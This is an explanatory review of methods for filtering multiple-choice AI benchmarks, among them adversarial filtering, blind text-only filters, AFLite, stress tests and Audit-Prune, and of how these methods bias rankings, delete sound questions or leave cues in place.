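If the right answer is "The boy is in front of people" and the question asks where he is, a program replaces "in front of" with related ideas, such as "behind". The ideas come from a database of common knowledge or from GPT-2, a language model. The candidates then go through three filters:

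1. A grammar checker corrects them.
2. A language model compares each one with a statement that combines the original question and its answer. Candidates with a similarity above 0.7 drop out, since they may be true.
3. CLIP rates how well each remaining candidate matches the image, and the top three become the distractors.

Although the paper calls this procedure "adversarial filtering", it trains no classifier and has no rounds, so it can't discover a wording cue that the researchers didn't anticipate. Such a cue probably exists, because a sentence generator wrote some of the distractors from a few key words. For example, it turned "boy", "direction" and "people" into "A boy is facing the same direction as the other people". Sentences like this stand out beside a short template answer because they are longer and more detailed, and the CLIP filter doesn't check for that. Keeping the distractors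 that best match the image can also make the right answer the worst match, as with GroundAttack.

People can answer most of the items correctly. On 100 automatically generated items, individual annotators chose the marked answer 83% of the time, and the majority of five chose it 95% of the time. On another 100, which workers had corrected, the figures were 89% and 99%. VL-BERT, an image-and-text model, scored 75.5% on the original questions but 55.0% on the new ones about the image. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's lack of understanding, but VL-BERT had also never trained on questions in the new style. After training on them, it scored 60.1%.

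### Penalising the model that did the filtering

If a program keeps the distractors that fool BERT, the benchmark may be harder for BERT than for an equally capable model with different weaknesses. Zellers and colleagues replied that BERT-Large, HellaSwag's filter, was still the best of the models they tested, so the items were hard for all of them. But BERT-Large was so far ahead on SWAG that filtering could have lowered its score more than the other models' scores and still left it first. Its accuracy fell 39 points from SWAG to HellaSwag, while the best earlier system's fell 26. On the other hand, BERT-Large kept 36% of its margin over chance and the earlier system only 24%.

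In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the penalty more directly. They filtered four text benchmarks with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on every filtered set. Their filter deletes whole questions instead of replacing distractors, but it also keeps what is hard for the filtering model. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. If the drops were due to chance, some models would have risen, so the penalty looks real.

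The choice of filter also changed the ranking of the other models, though some of this was probably noise. On one benchmark, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores are that close together, a few answers can change the ranking.

Zellers and colleagues tested how filter strength affects distractors, using WikiHow items that people had not yet checked. BERT-Large scored 63% when BERT-Base, a model about a third its size, did the filtering, and about 41% when it did the filtering itself. So difficulty depends heavily on whether the tested model is stronger than the filter.

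Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models and advise against using the filtering model to measure how hard the filtered dataset is. QASC used two models, but both were versions of BERT and probably shared most of their weaknesses.

### Distractors that are partly right

A distractor can fool a classifier because it is itself a good answer. Before anyone checked HellaSwag's filtered items, people chose the right ending only 60% of the time on those from video captions, compared with 93.5% on those from WikiHow. For QASC, three annotators marked every candidate that could be a valid answer, and the researchers removed any that even one of them had marked. They also dropped a fifth of the development and test questions.

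The usual remedy is to have people check the distractors, which largely works. In HellaSwag, workers replaced realistic-sounding endings over several rounds, and human accuracy on the caption items rose to 94%. But the checks also made the benchmark easier for models, with BERT-Large scoring 25.5% on the caption items before the checks and 51.7% on the finished test set. Evidently, some of the endings that people found too plausible had also led BERT to wrong answers.

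Some doubtful items remained. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 validation items, and people checked a sample. The model marked more than one option as correct in 8.0% of the items, and in 11.7% of those based on video captions.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two benchmarks with labels from five annotators per item. The stronger the filter, the less the annotators agreed about the remaining items. Low agreement can mean that an item is ambiguous, mislabelled or just difficult, and Phang and colleagues couldn't distinguish these with their data. In all three cases, a single marked answer is a poor guide to whether a model was wrong.

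### Unnatural wording

Filtering can also leave nonsensical sentences. Workers called 9.1% of SWAG's generated endings gibberish, compared with 0.7% of the real ones. Zellers and colleagues also asked workers why the right ending was better in 100 items that the best model had missed. Workers cited odd meaning or grammar in 18.1% of cases and fit with the context in 53.7%.

In HellaSwag, Gemini found language errors in the distractors of 68.6% of items and in the right answers of 24.1%. The gap per option is smaller, because the first figure counts an item if any of its three distractors has an error. About 32% of individual distractors have an error if errors occur independently, and more do if errors cluster in the same items.

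These errors help models. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, scored 65% on the items with language errors in the distractors and 62% overall, which implies about 55% on the rest. The errors may not explain the whole difference, since the two groups of items differ in other ways, including their source.

The filter is probably not the main cause of the faults. GPT wrote the faulty sentences, and a classifier that detected the faults would have replaced those sentences. The human check may have contributed, since it favours endings that people find absurd. These figures don't compare endings before and after filtering, so they don't show how much each step added.

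The faults seem to matter less for comparing models. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models on HellaSwag and on GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of about 1,500 items. The models ranked in much the same order on both, and GoldenSwag scores were no better than HellaSwag scores at predicting performance on eight other tasks.

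## Removing questions that can be answered from text

Some researchers delete whole questions that a model can answer from the text, whereas HellaSwag and QASC kept their questions and looked for better wrong answers. Deletion takes little work because it creates no new wording to check, but choosing what to delete is difficult. Researchers have done this by asking existing models to answer without the image, by training a model on the benchmark's own text, and by measuring particular features of the wording, such as negation.

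### Blind filters

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes the filtering that produced the MMStar benchmark. The researchers pooled 22,401 questions from six visual benchmarks. Some needed no image, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and a question about the shape of "the round dirt circle". Eight language models answered every question without the image, and the researchers kept those that no more than two models got right. That left 11,607 questions, from which three reviewers chose 1,500.

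The researchers then gave the finished benchmark to 22 language models without the images. The best scored 26.4%, against 24.6% by chance, and several scored far lower, probably because they often refused to answer. The researchers had used eight of the 22 to filter the questions, so low scores from those eight were expected. The other fourteen are better evidence that the filtering worked, but all are smaller than the open models in the filter, and a weaker model is less likely to pick up text cues that the filter missed.

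*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied a more lenient rule to MMMU, the set of exam-style questions. Four language models tried each question ten times without the image, and the filter removed a question if at least three of them answered it correctly more than half the time. One question asks for the five stages of a virus infection labelled in a figure, but only one option lists the stages in a sensible order. Llama 3 replied that it could not see the image and then chose the correct option.

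Yue and colleagues sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions and found that language models could still answer some of them, often from hints in the options. They therefore raised the number of options from four to ten and dropped 70 more questions. GPT-4o wrote the new options and people checked them. GPT-4o's accuracy with the images was 69.1% on MMMU's validation set, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options and 54.0% with ten. The lower chance of guessing correctly explains more than half of the last drop. A model that knows the answer to 53% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 64.7% with four options and about 58% with ten.

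### How ExAct filtered its questions

ExAct, the benchmark of sports, music and other physical skills, went through more checks than most. Yi, Pan and colleagues (*EXACT*, 2025) built it from comments that coaches and other experts had recorded while watching videos of people practising. GPT-4o condensed each comment into a short piece of feedback, which became the correct option, and then wrote four distractors. A distractor might change the action, for example from a three-point shot to a layup, or give a wrong reason for a real fault. They instructed GPT-4o in the prompt to avoid negative adjectives such as "improper" and "bad". This directly targets a sentiment cue, because many of the correct comments are praise and a critical distractor would stand out.

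Three checks followed:

1. **Length.** Every distractor had to be between 80% and 120% as long as the correct option and differ from it by no more than eight words. For a correct option of 20 words, that allows 16 to 24 words. For one of 50 words, the eight-word limit narrows the range to 42 to 58.
2. **Blind filter.** Several language models saw the five options without the video and had to say which one matched it. If more than 20% of the models chose the correct option, the item went.
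3. **Expert review.** Sixteen experts watched the videos, answered the items and discarded those in which a distractor was also true.

The length rule is symmetric, unlike the one in OmniVCBench, so it does not make the correct option the shortest. It may instead make the correct option the middle one in length. If each of the four distractors is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the correct option, two will be longer and two shorter in 37.5% of items. Always picking the option of middle length would then score 37.5%, against 20% for guessing. Comparing each option with the average length of all five, instead of with the correct one, would avoid this.

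ExAct's blind filter could remove only the questions that models of its time were able to guess. When Yi and colleagues released the benchmark, the best model they tested scored 44.70% with the video, and human experts scored 82.02%. A year later, in the audit by Song and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 80% from the answer options alone.

### A filter that works for one model

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) filtered 11,990 text-only, four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the answer options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov dropped every question the model got right at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

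The filter kept 8,128 questions. Here is what several models scored on them without seeing the question:

| Model | Options only | Expected from its letter habits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, which did the filtering | 20.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |

The last column shows what a model would score if it kept its preference for certain letters but ignored the wording. Llama 3.1 8B answers A 92% of the time, and A is correct more often than the other letters, so its 29.2% score is not evidence that it used the wording of the options. Most of the other models Ovcharov tested also scored about what their letter preferences alone would produce. The strongest models, however, answered about half the questions correctly.

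The models probably answered by knowing the law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a distractor says "various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code can tell which phrase comes from it. Choosing the option with the most words scored only 30.1% on the unfiltered questions, so length explains little, and Ovcharov found no evidence that the models had memorised the exam. The filter may therefore have failed mainly because it kept questions that can be answered from knowledge. A visual benchmark also needs to exclude such questions, and rewording the options for style would not make them unanswerable from knowledge.

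On a sample of the questions that the filter rejected, eleven of twelve other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% from the options alone. If one model can guess a question, others often can too, but a question that one model fails to guess may still be guessable by others.

### How many sound questions a blind filter deletes

A model that guesses is sometimes right, so a blind filter also removes questions whose text gives no clue to the answer. The table shows how often each rule would remove such a question if the models guessed at random and independently of each other.

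| Filter | Rule for deleting a question | Sound questions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 3 or more of 8 models are right | 32% |
| MMMU-Pro | 3 or more of 4 models are usually right | 5%, if a model repeats its guess on every try |
| ExAct | More than 20% of models are right | 26%, if there are five models |
| Ovcharov | 1 model is right in 5 or more of 8 orders | 3% |

Models do not guess independently. Most of the models in the legal study chose the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from independent guesses. Even if all eight of MMStar's models always made the same guess, its rule would still delete 25% of the sound questions. MMStar's filter deleted 48% of all questions, so a large share of the deleted questions may have been sound.

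*CaptionQA* (2025) asks one model each question ten times, with the options in a new order each time, and deletes the question if accuracy exceeds a threshold slightly above chance. Shuffling the options removes the effect of letter preferences, but a threshold so close to chance deletes many sound questions. With four options, a random guesser gets at least four out of ten right 22% of the time.

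*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied two filtering rules to 43 benchmarks with 386,324 items. The first deletes items that every model answers correctly with the image, and the second deletes items on which models without the image average at least two thirds of the marks. Together they deleted 30% of the items. *DatBench* (2026) tested 27 models without images and found that over 70% of the items in its "General" category could be answered that way. That share depends heavily on how many models must answer an item correctly for it to count, because on almost every four-option item at least one of 27 random guessers would be right.

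*HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, deletes or rewrites questions whose answers follow from the wording or from common knowledge, so that a model cannot score highly without using the image. The legal study suggests that this works only for models that are no better at guessing than whoever checked the questions. One advantage of *HumanSightBench* is that it asks for short answers, so it has no answer options that could give away the correct one.

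### AFLite

Kulgod and colleagues found that a model without training may score near chance on options that a trained model can see through. A filter can take this into account by training on the benchmark. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested a method called AFLite, which works like this:

1. Train a language or image model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers.
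2. Split the items at random. Train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the answers to the other part. Repeat with many random splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions made while that item was held out.
4. Delete a batch of the items with the highest scores, as long as the scores are above a threshold.
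5. Start again with the items that are left. Stop when too few items exceed the threshold, or when the data has shrunk to a minimum size.

For example, if an item was held out in 60 splits and the classifiers answered it correctly in 54, its score is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.75, it would be a candidate for deletion.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a text dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 182,000, and the accuracy of a strong model of the time fell from 92% to 62%. They also trained the same model on 182,000 random examples, to separate the effect of filtering from that of having less data. On one set of questions from HANS, a test made to catch models that rely on overlapping words, accuracy was 28.2% after training on all the data, 19.6% on the random subset and 46.3% on the filtered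 one. The three models did about equally well on several other tests, and the random subset gave the best result on questions that need world knowledge.

AFLite removes items that its classifiers predict easily. These classifiers are usually given the whole input, so AFLite can remove an item from a visual benchmark just because its picture is clear. When Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on a set of labelled photographs, it kept a monarch butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in odd poses but removed typical pictures of monarchs and chickadees. The remaining photographs are a harder test of recognition, but the removed ones were also valid tests. Finding questions that need no image requires a classifier that is given only the text.

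### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues look for questions that can be answered from text using a method they call the Test-set Stress-Test. They divide the benchmark's questions into five equal parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and have it answer the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question is scored using a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model came. Subtracting the same model's score before training separates what it already knew from what it learned from the benchmark.

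| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An ordinary blind test can miss patterns that a model could learn from a benchmark's questions. The untrained model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, about the same as on MMStar. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on those questions but by only 5.4 on MMStar, which shows that only VSI-Bench has strong patterns to learn.

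Some of the gains are uncertain. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often replied with a word instead of a letter, and counting those replies as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4. Repeated runs gave gains from about 13 to 18. On VSI-Bench, several questions share a video, so a model might learn facts about a particular room. Keeping all questions about one room in the same part of the data lowered the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0.

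A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of answer cues. Four fifths of MMStar is 1,200 questions, while the model that learned to answer the driving questions without images was trained on about 58,000. A model might need more examples than most test sets contain to learn a subtle pattern in phrasing.

Brown and colleagues also built a version that needs less compute, for benchmarks that generate their questions from templates. It uses a random forest (a large set of simple decision trees whose predictions are averaged) with features such as the typical size of each object. For VSI-Bench's questions about object size, almost all of the forest's success came from the average size of the object's category. Dishwashers are about 90 cm in their longest dimension and vary by about 3 cm, so a model can answer without seeing one. Ceiling lights average 72 cm but vary by 56 cm, so questions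 about their size are much harder to answer without the image.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

Iterative Bias Pruning, a procedure by Brown and colleagues, uses such scores to choose which questions to delete. A program scores every question, deletes a batch with the highest scores and rescores the rest, until it reaches a fixed limit on deletions or no score is above a threshold. Rescoring matters because deletion changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For example, deleting nearly all the counting questions with the answer "2" at once might leave "3" as the most common answer, and a model could learn to guess "3" instead.

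The version they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, does not come from this program. They wrote filters by hand for each type of question, using statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters deleted 2,768 of 5,130 questions, or 54%. A video model that they had trained on 10,000 similar questions then scored as follows:

| Questions | With video | Without video | Gap |
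|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| The 2,362 that remain | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| A random 46% | – | – | 12.4 |

A lower blind score after deletion proves little on its own. A blind model guessing on 100 four-option questions with no cues gets about 25 right. Deleting those 25 would reduce its score to zero, although the remaining questions are no better than before and another guesser would still score about 25% on them. The filters in VSI-Bench-Debiased mostly avoid this problem because they use answer statistics instead of this model's replies. The last row is a control, in which deleting 54% of the questions at random, repeated ten times, did not change the average gap. The wider gap after filtering therefore comes from which questions were removed, not how many.

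For Cambrian-S, a model trained for spatial questions, the gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0, whereas random deletion brought it only to 19.4. Across seven models, though, the gap grew by more than three points only for the two with the highest initial blind scores, and it shrank slightly for one. This makes sense if the other models were not using the deleted shortcuts.

Pruning also left much of the shortcut in place. Training raised the video model's blind score by 18.8 points on the original questions and by 11.7 points on the remaining ones. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their stress test on the pruned benchmark, and they say that a refined version should be tested before release.

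Automatic pruning did less well than the filters written by hand. When the program pruned each question type separately, deleting the same 54%, the gap was between 14.1 and 14.7, compared with 12.2 to 12.4 for random deletion. When it ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical questions together, deleting 19.5%, the gap stayed at 12.4. The people who wrote the filters knew which statistic mattered for each question type, while a single ranking compares scores that mean different things.

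On MMMU, where the model had gained little from training, pruning had no detectable effect. For another model, deleting the 100 multiple-choice questions with the largest gains from training changed the gap from 6.7 to 7.5. Deleting 100 questions at random, repeated a thousand times, gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8.

### Audit-Prune and named features

When a language model answers a question without the image, the cues it relied on remain unknown. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from features that a person can name. Its method, Audit-Prune, measures how well a few such features separate right answers from wrong ones, then deletes the pairs that contribute most to that separation.

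They developed it on TruthfulQA, a text benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its current form each question comes with one right and one wrong answer, 790 pairs in all. They computed six features of each answer, without looking at the question:

- the number of negation words, such as "no" and "not"
- whether the answer begins with a negation
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
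- the average length of a word
- the variety of the words

Logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, against 50% by chance. Most of the gain came from negation words. "No" appears in 195 right answers and 49 wrong ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 right answers and no wrong ones. In the Story Cloze Test, by contrast, "not" was more common in the wrong endings. Its writers made wrong endings by contradicting a story, whereas the right answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. The same word can therefore be a cue to a right or a wrong answer, depending on how people wrote the benchmark.

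Namjoo and colleagues measure separation by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. TruthfulQA's AUC was 0.715. They also tested the six features on thirteen other text benchmarks. The worst was HaluEval QA, at 0.973, because its invented answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3.

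To decide which pairs to delete, Audit-Prune gives each pair *i* a score, summed over the six features *f*:

*b*(*i*) = Σ |*β*(*f*)| × |*d*(*i*, *f*)| × *m*(*i*, *f*)

Here *β*(*f*) is the weight of feature *f* in the logistic regression. The term *d*(*i*, *f*) is the difference between the right and the wrong answer on that feature, divided by the feature's standard deviation. The term *m*(*i*, *f*) is 1 if this difference has the same sign as the average difference across the benchmark, and 0 if it doesn't.

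In an invented example, the question is whether goldfish forget everything within seconds. The right answer is "No, they do not; they can remember for months", and the wrong one is "Yes, they forget almost at once". The right answer has two more negations than the wrong one. With a standard deviation of 0.8 the difference is 2.5, and with a weight of 0.9 it adds 2.25 to the score. The right answer is also three words longer, which adds 0.15 if the standard deviation is 4 and the weight 0.2. Both differences follow the general pattern, so the pair scores 2.40 and is a good candidate for deletion. If the wrong answer contained the negations instead, they would add nothing to the score and the pair would probably stay. Such pairs are valuable because the shortcut fails on them.

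The program deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats this until the AUC is at most 0.53. Then it puts back any deleted pairs that don't push the AUC over the limit. On TruthfulQA it put back 89, for a final set of 476 pairs. Refitting after each deletion matters here too, since a version that scored all pairs only once could not get the AUC below 0.58.

| Pairs | AUC | Answers judged correctly |
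|---|---|---|
| All 790 | 0.715 | 68.9% |
| Random 476 | 0.715 | 69.2% |
| 476 chosen by AFLite | 0.603 | 58.1% |
| 476 chosen by Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 52.2% |

The design of the comparison with AFLite favours Audit-Prune, because the table measures exactly the six features that Audit-Prune tries to balance. AFLite uses numerical representations of the whole answer and may have removed other cues that the table doesn't measure.

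A better test is whether training on the cleaned set changes what a model learns. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers, built on the internal representations of language models, to recognise true answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer contained negation and hedging and the true one was a plain statement. Five of the nine did clearly better after training on the cleaned set than on the full one, by 11 to 21 points, but two of those five still scored below 50%, so they still partly associated negation and hedging with truth. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, none of the nine changed clearly.

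### Adding a sentiment feature

Audit-Prune has no feature for sentiment, and Namjoo and colleagues tested none. They expect others to design features for particular tasks, and the formula would work for sentiment without change. What follows is an inference from how the method works.

The seventh feature would be a sentiment score for each answer, from a ready-made classifier like the one Gat and colleagues applied to Social-IQ. If right answers are more positive on average, a pair with a positive right answer and a negative wrong one gets a high score, and the program deletes it early. A pair stays if its right answer is the negative one or if both answers have the same tone, because tone adds nothing to its score. For items with several distractors, the program could compare the right answer with the average of the distractors, though that would miss an option that stands out in some other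 way.

The share of items that balancing removes depends on how unevenly the right answers are split between positive and negative. In the birthday example, eight of ten right answers were positive and every distractor reversed the mood. Balancing the right answers would mean removing six of the eight positive items, leaving four items in total. In general, if a share *p* of right answers is positive and *p* is more than half, a share of 2(1 − *p*) of the items remains. That is 40% for *p* = 0.8 and 80% for *p* = 0.6.

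Real distractors don't always reverse the mood, so fewer items have to be removed. In the hypothetical two-option benchmark used earlier to estimate the effect of tone, the right answer was more positive in 51% of items, the wrong answer was more positive in 18.5%, and the two were tied in the rest. Deleting items from the first group until it was the same size as the second would keep 67.5% of the benchmark, and choosing the more positive option would then score 50%.

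Checking the result with a second sentiment tool would be wise. Rewriting the distractors instead of deleting items would keep the happy scenes.

### What deletion costs

The simplest drawback of removing questions is less precise scores. A score near 50% has a sampling margin of about 3.5 points with 790 pairs and about 4.5 points with 476. VSI-Bench is large enough to lose half its questions and still have a margin of two points, but a benchmark of a few hundred items is not.

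A bigger problem is that filtering changes the mix of questions. The filters for VSI-Bench deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Easy questions of this type went from 4% of the benchmark to 9%, while medium ones went from 7% to 2%. A model's average score can rise or fall for that reason alone, so Brown and colleagues present the pruned set as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement. In TruthfulQA, filtering kept 1 of 10 questions about politics and 6 of 22 about superstitions, but all 9 in the "Subjective" category.

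Some of the deleted questions were fair. The true answer to a question about a superstition is usually that nothing will happen, and a test of truthfulness should include such questions. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often the appropriate answer. Similarly, deleting questions about happy scenes from a visual benchmark because their answers are easy to guess leaves it with fewer ordinary situations.

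Deleting questions can also raise the share with wrong answer keys, as Song and colleagues found when they screened items for Video-Index. If 3% of questions have a wrong key, and the filter deletes half of the others but none of those, the share with wrong keys rises to almost 6%. ExAct guards against this by having experts review the questions after filtering.

Finally, a probe misses the cues that it can't represent, as SWAG's filter did. The six features missed much of what the answers in TruthfulQA reveal. Namjoo and colleagues note that an earlier group reached 83% by fine-tuning a small language model on the answers alone. Part of that score must come from knowledge, because a reader can often tell that a statement is false without seeing the question. Text-only probes also miss any cue that depends on the image.

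The choice of probe also affects which questions are removed. Brown and colleagues selected 200 questions from VSI-Bench with a language model and 1,000 with a random forest, and only 68 questions were on both lists. When they replaced the language model with another of similar size, about 60% of the 1,000 highest-scoring questions stayed the same.
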